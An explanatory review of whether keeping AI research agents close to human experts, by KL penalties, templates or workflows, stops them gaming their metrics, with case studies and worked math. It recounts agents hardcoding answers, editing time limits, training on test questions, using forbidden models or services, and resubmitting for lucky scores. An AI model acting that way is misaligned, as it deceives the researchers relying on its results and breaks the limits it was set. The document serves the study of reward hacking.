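# Does staying close to human expert behavior keep AI research agents from gaming their metrics?

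## Research agents, their metrics and what it means to anchor them to human experts

A research agent is an AI system that proposes, runs and reports experiments with little human help. Most current ones are large language models with access to tools. They write code, run it, read the results and decide what to try next. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) count a system as a research agent only if it, rather than a person, selects the next action within at least one stage of research. The most ambitious systems take a project from an idea to a finished manuscript.

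People steer AI research agents with an outcome metric, a number that scores a research result, such as accuracy on a benchmark, a speedup or a reviewer's rating. Some agents have raised this number without doing the research it is meant to measure. One proposed protection is to keep an agent's behavior close to that of human experts, on the assumption that experts rarely cheat and that an agent that acts like them will rarely cheat either. An anchor is anything derived from experts that keeps an agent's behavior close to theirs.

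### What happens in one cycle

Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) ran a small but complete example in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*. Their app checks whether users have memorized passages of the Quran. It needs a program that takes a noisy speech-recognition transcript, identifies the verses recited and splits the transcript by verse. They had two commercial coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, each write the program from scratch, with 258 transcripts for scoring it.

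In each cycle, the agent thought of one change, wrote it into the program and saved that version. It then ran a scoring script that added up three kinds of error: wrong verses, words assigned to the wrong verse, and failure to reject recordings that were not recitation. Lower scores were better, and the blank program scored 2.0. The agent logged the result, kept the change if the score had improved, and otherwise went back to the earlier version. It repeated this for at most 30 experiments or one hour.

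*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes nearly the same steps for research on training AI models, and sets a hard limit on how long each experiment can run so that one bad idea can't use up the computing budget. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) calls the best result so far the "champion", and each new hypothesis has to beat it.

The scoring script, the transcripts and the limits on time and experiments make up the evaluation harness, which runs an experiment and computes its score. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes this from the agent harness, the software that lets a model act as an agent.

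The app's developers wanted a program that would handle the next user's recitation, but they could only measure error on recordings they already had, so their score was a proxy. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a measure that correlates with the true goal across the situations that some base policy, or rule for choosing actions, leads to. In one of its examples, traffic control, average speed is a fair stand-in for short commutes as long as cars drive roughly the way people drive, but the correlation may not hold once an optimizer finds some other way to raise average speed. Anchoring an agent to the base policy is meant to keep it in situations where the correlation holds.

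The gap between score and progress gets harder to see in larger research projects. Ding and colleagues point out that a finished manuscript may rest on a weak baseline, a run that nobody can reproduce, or one result picked afterwards from many attempts. Of the 24 working systems they examined, 83% had public code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces that would let an outsider check how the agent got its score.

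### Gaming, and what looks like gaming

Gaming, also called reward hacking or specification gaming, means raising the outcome metric without making the research progress it stands for. In the Quran study, Codex finished with an average error of 0.007 and Claude Code with 0.078. But Codex's three final programs each contained between 19 and 41 hardcoded verse numbers, largely answers to particular recordings in the evaluation set, while Claude Code's contained none. Memorized answers lower the error on those recordings without making the program more accurate for new users.

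In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) distinguish solutions that meet a task's literal requirements but miss its purpose from behavior that breaks the environment's intended limits. Codex's memorized verses are an example of the first kind. The AI Scientist, an early research agent, did the second when it edited its own code to extend its time limit.

Laidlaw and colleagues use a narrower test. They count a proxy as hacked only when optimizing it leaves the true goal worse off than the base policy would have. Codex's memorized answers were gaming even though the rest of its work was probably good. Askarbekuly and colleagues ran both agents again with a held-out evaluation, a test that the agent neither sees nor optimizes, and Codex's programs made fewer errors in finding and splitting verses (0.085 against 0.121). The memorization also disappeared. But besides adding the held-out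 evaluation, the researchers had stopped showing expected answers in the error reports, told the agents about the hidden data and isolated the runs from one another, so we can't tell which of the four changes was responsible.

Some bad results come from gaps in an agent's method rather than from gaming the metric. In that second study, one recording was not recitation, and Codex lost ground on it because its method did not cover that case and its code failed to reject the recording.

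Luck is harder to tell from gaming, because it too raises the metric without improving the held-out result. Suppose an agent tries four changes, measures each on a small test and keeps the one that scores highest. That change may have won partly through a lucky measurement, so its score overstates its quality. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this effect in language models that rewrote their own instructions. With 16 test items, the final score exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out items by 13 to 20 points. With 256 test items, the excess was 1 to 5 points. In their model of the process, every accepted change can show a gain while real performance falls. This happens when all the proposed changes are slightly harmful, and performance falls faster the more candidates the loop tries per round. So a gap between metric and held-out result that widens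 with heavier search is not enough to establish gaming without also examining what the agent did.

Similarly, a program's good score is firmer evidence for the code than for the idea behind it. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Implementation Lottery*, had agents implement the same written ideas many times on classification tasks. The selected program beat fresh implementations of its own idea by about 0.4 accuracy points on average, but by only about 0.03 on the median task.

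Some surprising behavior is real progress. In its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played its now-famous Move 37 on a line where convention ruled out that kind of move. Dharna and colleagues recount that observers wondered whether the operator had made a mistake, but the move helped AlphaGo win the game. Anthropic describes a less clear case, in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 was marked as failing a flight-booking test because it found a loophole in the booking policy that left the customer better off than the expected answer would have. Whether that is gaming depends on whether the test was meant to measure helping the customer or following the policy.

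Cases like Move 37 are a problem for anchoring agents to human experts, because a penalty on unusual behavior is as large for a brilliant move as for an exploit that experts would use equally rarely.

### Four kinds of anchor

The most literal anchor is a KL penalty. During training, the agent loses points for departing from a reference policy, which is a model of how to behave. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, calls this a "soft anchor", one that discourages departures but doesn't forbid them.

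Training on experts' work or judgments acts earlier. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual recipe. A model first imitates good answers written by people. Then people compare pairs of its answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. Imitation starts the agent near human behavior, but the judgments become the score, and an agent can game a learned score like any other. Liu and colleagues give this as a reason for adding a KL penalty, without which the model may drift away and exploit weaknesses in the reward model. *ReviewGuard* (2026), a system for peer review, combines such training with a penalty. It trains an "Expert" reviewer model, freezes it, and penalizes later training for moving away from it.

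An agent can also start its run from a human idea. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), agents began with three public recipes for training models and improved all of them without human intervention during the search. The human contribution is strongest at the first step, and nothing after that pulls the agent back toward the original idea.

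People can also design the workflow. The Quran agents worked under a written protocol that required them to test one idea per experiment and to prefer the simpler of two equally good programs. Rules like these make an agent work in the order a careful researcher would, but they don't dictate which ideas it tries. Codex still memorized answers in all three runs despite the protocol.

Many forms of human involvement do not count as anchoring. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), experts built the tasks, but the training had no KL term, so no penalty kept the model's way of solving them close to an expert's. A scoring script that the agent cannot edit is not an anchor either, because it blocks one exploit whether or not the agent behaves like a human.

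### The KL-penalized objective

Most of the theory concerns the KL penalty, because it comes with an equation. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, write the objective in this form:

J(π) = E[r(x)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the agent's policy, which gives a probability to every possible output x; r(x) is the score of that output; and π₀ is the reference policy. In words, the agent maximizes its expected score minus beta times its KL divergence from the reference policy. The divergence is

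KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[log π(x) − log π₀(x)]

where both averages run over the agent's own outputs. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows when the agent often does things that the reference policy rarely does. Beta, the penalty strength, works as an exchange rate: it fixes how much extra score justifies a departure of one nat. The objective has an exact solution, a reweighted copy of the reference policy.

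Suppose, as a made-up example, that the reference policy takes a certain shortcut in one run out of a hundred. An agent that always takes it, and otherwise behaves like the reference, has a divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. With beta at 0.1, the penalty is 0.46 points of score, so the shortcut has to raise the score by roughly that much before taking it every time is worthwhile. If the reference policy instead takes the shortcut in half its runs, the penalty is only 0.07 whether the agent always takes it or never does, so it discourages honesty as much as cheating. The protection the penalty gives therefore depends on the anchor's gaming rate, meaning how often the reference policy would game the metric in the same situation.

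Beta also limits how much the agent can improve. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, observe that a policy can come within a small margin of the best possible score only if beta, the penalty strength, is no larger than roughly that margin. Large gains over a fixed reference therefore require a smaller beta.

### How human is the reference policy?

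The reference policy is only partly human, and less so over time. A language model first learns from text written mostly by people, but the reference policy is typically the model after supervised fine-tuning, and the fine-tuning data may not come from people. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains models to reason with tools, used another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to synthesize training data. Even the human data probably includes little that shows expert researchers at work, as opposed to people writing on the internet.

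The reference policy can also change during training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that long training runs sometimes broke down, in one case with a sharp drop in programming scores. Replacing the reference policy with a fresh copy and restarting the optimizer allowed training to recover. Huang and colleagues prove, for the algorithms they study, that repeated resets to the most recent policy let training reach the best policy even under a strong penalty. But after a few resets, the penalty keeps the agent close to its own recent policy, and if that policy has begun to game its metric, the penalty helps preserve that behavior. When the reference is meant to anchor the model, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, recommends keeping the original and either raising the penalty's weight, beta, or stopping earlier. However, in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward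 Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), resets worked better than a gradually weakening penalty toward a fixed reference, perhaps because they kept the model in a region where the reward model was still reliable.

A KL term in a training recipe does not show that the model is anchored to people, because the reference it is compared with may not be human. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), for example, trains models from scratch in its controlled experiments and penalizes divergence from the model's own latest snapshot, purely to keep training stable.

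Many recipes for training reasoning models now leave out the KL penalty. *Magistral* (2025), which describes a reasoning model from the French company Mistral, removes it because the model moved far from the reference anyway and storing a copy of the reference model took computing power. *Learning When to Think* (2026) sets beta to zero because the penalty would discourage strategies that the base model rarely produces. But most papers in the survey that speaks of a soft anchor do include a penalty, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the training of DeepSeek-R1, a prominent reasoning model, as KL-penalized. Developers who drop the penalty often do so because it holds the model to familiar behavior, which is also what would make it a safeguard. Findings about strongly anchored models may not carry over to the research agents that people use.

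### Two questions

To judge whether an anchor keeps a research agent from gaming its metric, we need to know how much less an anchored agent games than an unanchored one at a given optimization pressure, and how that difference changes as the pressure rises. Optimization pressure is how hard the agent, or its training, optimizes the metric. It rises with more training steps, more candidates tried, longer runs, or a smaller beta. When the anchor is a starting idea or a workflow, there is no beta, so the pressure comes from the other sources.

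*What Broke & Why* describes runs in which reward climbs steadily, divergence from the reference grows without limit, and the score on a held-out test falls, typically between steps 100 and 300. Someone who stopped such a run at step 50 could easily have concluded that the weak penalty was working.

Comparing agents at equal pressure can also mislead. A penalty can slow honest improvement as well as gaming, so an anchored agent may game less after 300 steps merely because it has made less progress. It is more informative to compare the two agents at the same metric score and see which does better on a held-out evaluation.

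## What research agents have done to their metrics

Most reports of gaming describe a single setup, so they don't let us compare anchored and unanchored agents. They do show what gaming looks like in research agents, how people found it, and what anchor, if any, was in place.

### A time limit inside the experiment file

The best-known case, the AI Scientist, is also one of the weakest. Researchers at Sakana AI, the University of Oxford and the University of British Columbia built this agent to automate whole machine learning research projects. *The AI Scientist* (2024) describes three incidents from its runs. In one, the agent wrote a command into its experiment code that relaunched the program, and the copies multiplied until a person intervened. In another, it saved a copy of the model after every training update, which took up nearly a terabyte of storage. In the third, when some experiments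 ran past their time limit, it tried to extend the limit in the code instead of making the experiments faster.

Only the time limit has much to do with gaming, since runaway processes and a full disk don't improve results. The developers wrote in the original paper that the system had "minimal direct sandboxing". But Dharna and colleagues, who later reproduced the edits, described the setting as a controlled sandbox with hardcoded time limits, which makes it sound as if the system escaped containment.

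A reader of the released code raised a more serious objection. In The AI Scientist, a coding assistant repeatedly edits one script, experiment.py, which starts from a template that a person wrote. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), an independent test of the system, describes the same process, with up to five rounds of edits. A separate program then runs the script, and in the released version the agent apparently can't modify that program. The reader pointed out that the published screenshot shows a change to timing code inside experiment.py, the file the agent was told to edit. The released prompts don't mention the time limit or forbid changing it.

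The same reader had a mundane explanation for the relaunch. The prompt told the agent that "we will run" a certain command after each change, and the agent seems to have concluded that its change should run the command. The screenshots match none of the released logs, and the one showing the time limit probably comes from an earlier version of the code. The reader therefore couldn't rule out that the earlier version contained some warning.

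Most of this objection is right. If the timer was in the file that the agent was supposed to edit, the agent didn't tamper with the evaluation harness. But the developers meant the limit to bind, and when the agent reached it, it changed the limit instead of speeding up the experiment. As far as anyone can tell, nobody had explained the limit to the agent, so the incident doesn't show that it knowingly broke a rule. Nor is this clearly gaming, because an experiment that runs for longer may still be a good one.

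The AI Scientist had a loose anchor in its human-written template, and it stayed close to that template. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* found that the agent made small changes at each step and mostly reworked what the template provided. That closeness did not determine how the agent would treat the time limit. An engineer who discussed the incident online recalled junior colleagues who also "fixed" a failing test by raising its timeout. If such fixes are common in the code a model learned from, the anchor's gaming rate is high here, and a KL penalty will do little to stop them.

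The AI Scientist also produced bad results unrelated to limits or scores. In the independent test, five of twelve ideas never ran because of coding errors. One experiment that should have compared four settings used the same setting throughout, which made its results worthless. The agent didn't notice.

### Shortcuts around the research question

A clearer case comes from Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), published in April. The research problem was how people might one day supervise AI models more capable than themselves. Researchers study a small version of it by having a weak model teach a stronger one, and they score the result by the "performance gap recovered":

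PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

Here W is the weak teacher's performance, S is the strong model's performance after learning from that teacher, and C is the performance the strong model would reach with correct labels. A score of 0 means the strong model did no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct labels.

Two human researchers spent seven days improving four promising methods from earlier work and reached 0.23. Anthropic then set nine copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6 to work, each with a place to run code, a forum for sharing findings, and a remote server that scored each idea. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

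Some of the agents gamed the score. On math problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the strong model always choose that answer. In a coding task, the model had to predict whether code was correct, and an agent ran the code against some tests and read off the result. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries, so they don't account for the 0.97.

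Both shortcuts raise S, and with it the PGR, without the weak teacher contributing anything. They would also be hard to catch with a standard held-out evaluation, because the most common answer is probably a good guess on new math problems too, and running a new program still shows whether it works. The higher accuracy would be real, but we would learn nothing from it about how a weak supervisor can teach a strong model, and somebody has to look at the method to see that. Anthropic similarly recommends that people inspect both the methods and the results of automated researchers, and that the agents be unable to tamper with the evaluation.

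The legitimate methods, which the agents had developed on chat data, were also partly fitted to their setting. The best one scored 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human baseline. The runner-up scored 0.75 on math and made the coding results worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement, though it cautions that this was a single early trial with a simple scoring method. This kind of drop could happen without gaming, because a method that nine agents have tuned for 800 hours on one pair of models will tend to suit that pair.

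Humans gave the agents little guidance. Each agent received a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data, and was otherwise free. Without those directions, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score. Requiring agents to propose ideas, then plan, then write code hurt progress badly. This workflow was the closest to an orderly human procedure, which suggests that some forms of anchoring hold agents back. The comparisons don't show whether the directions or the workflow changed how often the agents gamed their metrics.

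### Gains that an expert would not accept

METR, an organization that measures the abilities of AI agents, found a more ambiguous kind of gaming in a July 2026 study. The study used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight GPUs. The clock stops when the small model reaches a fixed loss, or prediction error, on held-out text. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR had six AI models start from the 78th record, 85.56 seconds, and spent up to $10,000 on each run over five days.

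Some of the agents' gains were only noise. Training time varies from run to run, so METR took every solution reported as progress and ran it at least 40 more times. The apparent improvements by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared. The two strongest models' improvements shrank to about 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1% for GPT-5.5, roughly what one or two human contributions achieve.

METR then asked the speedrun's human maintainer which of these two models' ten main changes belonged in the shared code. The maintainer would have accepted seven and rejected three. One of the rejected changes had no effect on speed. The other two saved time by fitting the end of training very closely to the exact loss at which the clock stops, and the maintainer called them brittle. METR regards changes like these as a special case of reward hacking. The maintainer was less critical, saying that some of the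 underlying techniques are reasonable but that the agents pushed them too far. The maintainer estimated that about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's would have been acceptable, which leaves gains of roughly 0.9 and 0.5 percentage points.

Rerunning the code could not have exposed the brittle changes, because the training was faster and the model did reach the target. It took somebody who knew that the contest is meant to find techniques that help with other models (the Muon optimizer, now in wide use, came out of this speedrun). A trick that works only at a loss of 3.28 doesn't serve that purpose. The maintainer similarly complained that many of the accepted changes were "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 alone produced about 650 variants, most of them small adjustments of a few settings, whereas human contributors more often change the model's architecture or the software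 around it.

In early versions of the task, METR saw the agents try cruder ways of cheating, so it moved the timer and the validation code into files they could not edit. The gaming in the final runs happened despite these changes.

Human experts wrote most of the starting code, though AI had already contributed some of it. Nothing during the run kept the agents close to the way experts work. The maintainer judged the changes only afterwards, so that review could correct the score but could not influence what the agents tried.

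METR also threw out an earlier set of runs because they started from the 12th record, which was old enough for the models to have learned about later records in training. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote in its notes that it would apply known speedrun improvements, and then did. An agent that reproduces the experts' own solutions is following them about as closely as an agent can. Its speedup is real, but it badly overstates what the agent can discover.

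### Breaking explicit rules

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) has explicit rules about what counts as an exploit, which in the speedrun was partly a matter of taste. An agent gets a base model, one that has learned to continue text but not yet to follow instructions, and has ten hours on a single GPU to make it as good as possible at a particular benchmark. Four base models and seven benchmarks give 28 combinations. The agent may not train on the benchmark's test questions, change the evaluation code or substitute a different model. Otherwise it has complete freedom. It receives no starter code, data or recommended method, so the only expert practice it has to draw on in the task is what the agent absorbed in its own training.

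The benchmark's designers tightened these safeguards after early trials with simpler prompts. In those trials, OpenAI's Codex agent altered the evaluation code to inflate its scores, and Claude downloaded a finished, instruction-following model instead of training the one it had received. *BAITBENCH* (2026), another study of gaming by research agents, also says that several of the rules look like patches added after preliminary experiments. Rank and colleagues also had a language model inspect each run for violations, and a run that failed received the untrained base model's score.

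The agents generally understood the rules. Many restated them in their notes, and Claude once considered using a forbidden model, reread its instructions and went back to the permitted one. But when Rank and colleagues extended the evaluation to more agents, inspections produced 23 flags for training on forbidden data, across five agents. Claude Opus 4.6 had 12 flags in 84 runs, GPT-5.3 Codex had one substantive flag, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had none.

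Some of the flagged behavior was clearly deliberate, and some may have been accidental. Most commonly, an agent loaded the benchmark's questions and trained on them directly. Others copied individual questions into data that they labeled as synthetic, or studied which test questions the model got wrong and wrote training examples to match. Agents sometimes stated in code comments that they aimed to memorize the benchmark, which is hard to explain as a mistake. But one agent used a public dataset containing problems derived from the benchmark, which a person could easily do by mistake. GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on a file that was named as training data but held the evaluation questions. The resulting scores are worthless in either case, but only the deliberate copying is evidence that an agent put the metric ahead of the task.

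Two of the violations came after repeated failures. About two and a half hours into its run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it was not allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's paid service. At around seven hours, after several failed attempts at training, it used the service for that anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the text the agent could still see, so it may have forgotten the rule more than defied it. Kimi K2.5 submitted a ready-made model after all its attempts at training had produced garbage, and explained why in its code.

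There is only thin evidence that more capable agents game their metrics more. Rank and colleagues suspect that they do, because Opus 4.6 had both the highest average score (23.2%) and the most flags. But Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 21.6% and had no flags, and Kimi K2.5, which cheated in the widest variety of ways, scored only 10.3%.

How often an agent breaks the rules seems to depend heavily on the task. Eight of Opus 4.6's 12 flags concerned HumanEval, a programming benchmark that accounted for only 12 of its 84 runs. If each flag belongs to a separate run, the agent broke the rules in two-thirds of its HumanEval runs and about 6% of the others. The overall rate of 12 in 84 describes neither group well and would have been different with another mix of benchmarks.

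*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the PostTrainBench team re-audited its leaderboard after agents had built training data around held-out questions, trained on the outputs of outside models, and submitted finished models in place of the assigned ones. The team published a hardened version of the benchmark in July 2026.

Rules worked better in preliminary experiments by Li and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta. Their agents rarely gamed the metric when the instructions explicitly prohibited it. The two findings may not conflict, since the studies used different tasks and mostly different models, and a general ban on gaming may work better than a list of forbidden acts. Such a ban is an alternative to anchoring, because it targets the exploit directly and takes almost no effort to add. Any test of an anchor should therefore give the unanchored agents the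 same instruction. Otherwise, researchers may credit the anchor with a reduction in gaming that the instruction alone could have produced.

### What an expert can miss

People eventually found at least some of the gaming in these studies, but case studies from Arcadia Impact show how easily a researcher can overlook it. Arcadia's alignment team runs automated research and analyzes the logs. In each run, four to six Claude agents worked on a task for about 16 hours. They submitted findings, received a score on a held-out metric, and could see one another's work and a shared leaderboard. A single run produced a couple of hundred submissions, more than most people would read carefully.

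One task was to teach a model bundles of made-up concepts without damaging its coherence. The score climbed steadily, and the researcher in charge reported that the run had gone well and all the agents had stayed focused. The team then copied individual agents' conversations at various points and asked the copies what they were working on. One agent had stopped its own experiment to copy a competitor's. Another had decided that the public test was uninformative, and it was optimizing directly against the held-out score. A third had concluded that the held-out score was mostly noise, and it made more than ten nearly identical submissions in a row, hoping for a lucky result.

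Repeated submission inflates a score in the same way as the lucky measurements that Hu and Tang studied. If the noise in a score is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical submissions will score on average about 1.5 points above its true quality.

Arcadia's team considered these lapses too small to have spoiled the whole run. In another run, the agents' work became almost entirely gaming. They had to collect evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions were spreading among AI safety researchers, and another language model scored the drafts. The agents soon worked out that its scores were inconsistent, and they resubmitted the same text repeatedly. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The researchers then asked for better work, but the agents kept prioritizing their original instruction to maximize the score. The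 team suspects that fixing the conclusion in advance may have signaled to the agents that honest evidence was not the point.

The expert also made the opposite mistake. When the team repeated the blog-post task with a different model, the expert dismissed the whole run, even though the conversations showed stretches of real work. One agent, restarted with an empty memory, stopped resubmitting its rivals' drafts and began collecting data from an online forum. It then lost first place on the leaderboard and went back to chasing the score.

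In Arcadia's most successful run, the agents had to give a model a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a trigger sets off, that would survive further training. They reached the top score almost immediately, so the official metric could no longer show improvement. They then devised harder tests of their own and used those to improve their methods. A second attempt went much the same way. The team thinks the agents pursued the purpose of the task once they had nothing left to gain from chasing the score. Two runs of one task can't establish that, but it fits with the agent that went back to score-chasing when its rank fell.

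Li and colleagues studied more systematically how hard it is to spot gaming. They built HackBench, a collection of 169 records of research agents working on 13 machine learning tasks. Every record contains gaming, which they sorted into eight categories.

| Category | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Fabrication | Invents or duplicates results |
| Grader hijack | Changes the evaluation code or something it depends on |
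| Label leakage | Uses held-out data to train, select or predict |
| Omission | Leaves unfavorable outcomes out of the reported figure |
| Synthetic substitution | Swaps the intended data, model or evaluation for an easier one |
| Skipping the work | Submits something trivial or recycled |
| Overfitting | Exploits known properties of the test data |
| Measurement exploit | Exploits what the scoring function happens to measure |

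Much of what happened in PostTrainBench counts as label leakage or synthetic substitution, and the brittle speedrun changes come closest to measurement exploits. The agent that ignored its weak teacher is harder to classify. It fabricated nothing and its method worked, but it answered a different question from the one the researchers asked. A checklist of suspicious actions could miss this case.

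The median record in HackBench has 264 commands and over a million characters, and the median number of gaming commands is one, so a reviewer who samples a few dozen commands would usually see only ordinary work. Language models that read the whole record did better, but even the best, Claude Opus 5, found on average only 73% of the gaming commands in a record, and about 30% of the commands it flagged were not gaming.

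Only 41 of the 169 records contain gaming that agents committed on their own. Agents gamed so rarely under an explicit ban, and in so few ways, that Li and colleagues created the other 128 by having a language model insert gaming commands into real records and adjust the later output to match. Two other models checked the results, and people settled the disagreements. Records contain up to 383 gaming commands, but the median of one largely reflects how much gaming the researchers chose to insert, rather than how much agents do on their own, because three-quarters of the records were made this way. The collection also leaves out every run without gaming, so we can't use it to estimate how often gaming happens.

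### What the cases can and cannot establish

These agents' language models learned from largely human text, but the agents still trained on test questions or resubmitted the same draft in the hope of a better score. The cases therefore rule out the most optimistic version of the anchoring idea, that a model learns enough of honest researchers' habits from human writing to need no further protection. They are weaker evidence against an explicit anchor such as a KL penalty, because the case reports don't show whether, or how closely, later training held these models to a human-like reference.

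We also can't infer from these cases how often agents game their metrics in other settings. People write up runs in which something odd happened, and they miss some of the gaming even when they look for it. PostTrainBench at least reports how many runs it examined, but its count of gaming depends on a language model's judgments, which Rank and colleagues acknowledge may err in either direction.

The effect of an anchor is even harder to infer. The AI Scientist started from a human template, Anthropic's agents from human suggestions, and METR's agents from largely human code. Researchers in all three studies reported unwanted behavior, but none compared how often the same agents gamed their metrics with and without the anchor. The anchors might have prevented a lot of gaming or none, and the incident reports would look much the same either way, because they don't include exploits that agents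 never tried.

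## Theory: when closeness to a reference policy limits gaming

Case reports can't show how much gaming an anchor prevents, but we can calculate it for a KL penalty if we assume the agent's training finds the best possible policy for its objective. The answer depends heavily on whether gaming scores higher on the metric than honest work does.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

The agent maximizes its expected score minus beta times its KL divergence from the reference policy π₀. Since r(x) is the same as β · log exp(r(x)/β), we can move the score inside the logarithm and write the objective as

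J(π) = −β · E[log π(x) − log(π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β))]

The product π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) is almost a policy. It gives every output a weight, but the weights don't add up to one. Dividing by their sum, Z, fixes that:

π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

In terms of this new policy, the objective is

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The agent cannot affect the first term. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

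We find the best policy by multiplying each output's reference probability by exp(score/beta) and rescaling. With beta at 1, an extra point of score makes an output about 2.7 times as likely relative to the others. With beta at 0.1, it makes the output about 22,000 times as likely. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, however rare that output was under the reference policy. Korbak and colleagues interpret the penalized version as Bayesian updating, with the reference policy as the prior and the score as the evidence.

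He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, a study of image generators, compare two outputs directly, which gets rid of Z:

π*(a) / π*(b) = [π₀(a) / π₀(b)] · exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

### When gaming and honest work score the same

If a gamed success and an honest success earn the same score, the exponential equals 1, so the ratio of their probabilities stays what it was in the reference policy, at every beta. Training makes both more common by the same factor, at the expense of failures. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, describe such training as a filter on the outputs that a checker accepts.

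In a hypothetical research task, the reference policy succeeds honestly in 9% of attempts, games the metric in 1% and fails in 90%. Failures score 0 and both kinds of success score 1. At a beta of 1, the weights for honest success, gaming and failure are 9 × 2.72, 1 × 2.72 and 90, so gaming makes up 2.3% of attempts. That share rises to 4.5% at a beta of 0.5 and 9.4% at 0.2. As beta falls toward zero, the failures disappear and gaming approaches 10% of attempts but never exceeds it, because there are always nine honest successes for each gamed one.

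Even with this protection, the agent can end up gaming almost ten times as often as the reference policy did. The filter preserves the ratio of gaming to honest success, which can be high on a hard task even if the reference policy rarely games. If the reference policy games 1% of the time and succeeds honestly 0.1% of the time, gaming approaches 91% of the agent's attempts. Research tasks are often hard in this way. Two of the violations in PostTrainBench came after hours of failed training, when honest success had presumably become unlikely.

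Training can raise gaming's share of successes across all tasks even though the share within each task stays the same. It adds the most successes on tasks where the reference policy mostly failed, so the overall share rises if gaming is common among the successes on those tasks. In the small test environment that Li, Pandey and Chen built, this effect alone raised the overall share by 5.7 percentage points.

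The proof assumes that the reference policy gives every possible output some probability, that the checker never rejects a correct answer, and that training reaches the exact optimum. The first assumption holds for language models, but a research metric can easily score a good result too low, and real training stops short of the optimum. When two answers earn the same score, gradient training without a penalty tends to favor whichever is already more common. That would help honest work in the 9-to-1 example and gaming on the harder task. A model also uses the same parameters for every task, so training on one task changes its behavior on others. In the experiments, this pushed gaming above or below the filter's prediction, depending on the setup.

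The result also requires a beta above zero. At zero, an agent that always games and an agent that always works honestly are equally good solutions if both score 1, and nothing in the objective favors the reference policy's mix of the two. So we can't assume that the filter result covers the many training recipes that leave out the penalty.

### When gaming pays more

Now suppose that gaming scores 2 and an honest success still scores 1. The table compares the best policies in the two cases.

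| Beta | Honest, equal scores | Gamed, equal scores | Honest, gaming scores 2 | Gamed, gaming scores 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 9% | 1% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 21% | 2% | 20% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 5% | 32% | 26% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 9% | 6% | 94% |

Extra reward for gaming has little effect on honest work when beta is 1, but it matters more than any other factor when beta is 0.2. Honest successes peak at about 32% of attempts when beta is near 0.44, and lowering beta further replaces honest work with gaming. The metric improves throughout as beta falls, so a developer who watched only the metric would not see the loss of honest work.

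In general, gaming overtakes honest work once beta falls below

(extra score from gaming) / ln(honest successes per gamed success in the reference policy)

In the example, the threshold is 1/ln 9, or about 0.46. If the reference policy gamed a hundred times less often, in 0.01% of attempts, the threshold would drop only to 1/ln 900, or about 0.15. Because the threshold depends on a logarithm, even a reference policy that games much less often allows only a modest reduction in beta before gaming takes over.

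The protection therefore depends on how the metric assigns scores. Pass/fail metrics, such as whether a program passes its tests, come closest to the favorable case, because a gamed pass counts the same as an honest one. Accuracy and speedup are less favorable, because honest work plus an exploit scores higher than the honest work alone. Agents can often add an exploit this way, as METR's agents did when they combined acceptable speedups with brittle ones.

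Developers could cap the score at a level that honest work often reaches. Gaming would then earn no more than good honest work, and the filter result would apply again. A commenter on the blog post *When to use quantilization* suggests something similar for teachers whose pay depends on their students' test scores. With a pass mark, good teachers can be fairly confident of passing without teaching to the test, though bad teachers will still teach to it. In research, however, a cap removes the reward for results above it, which are often the ones people want.

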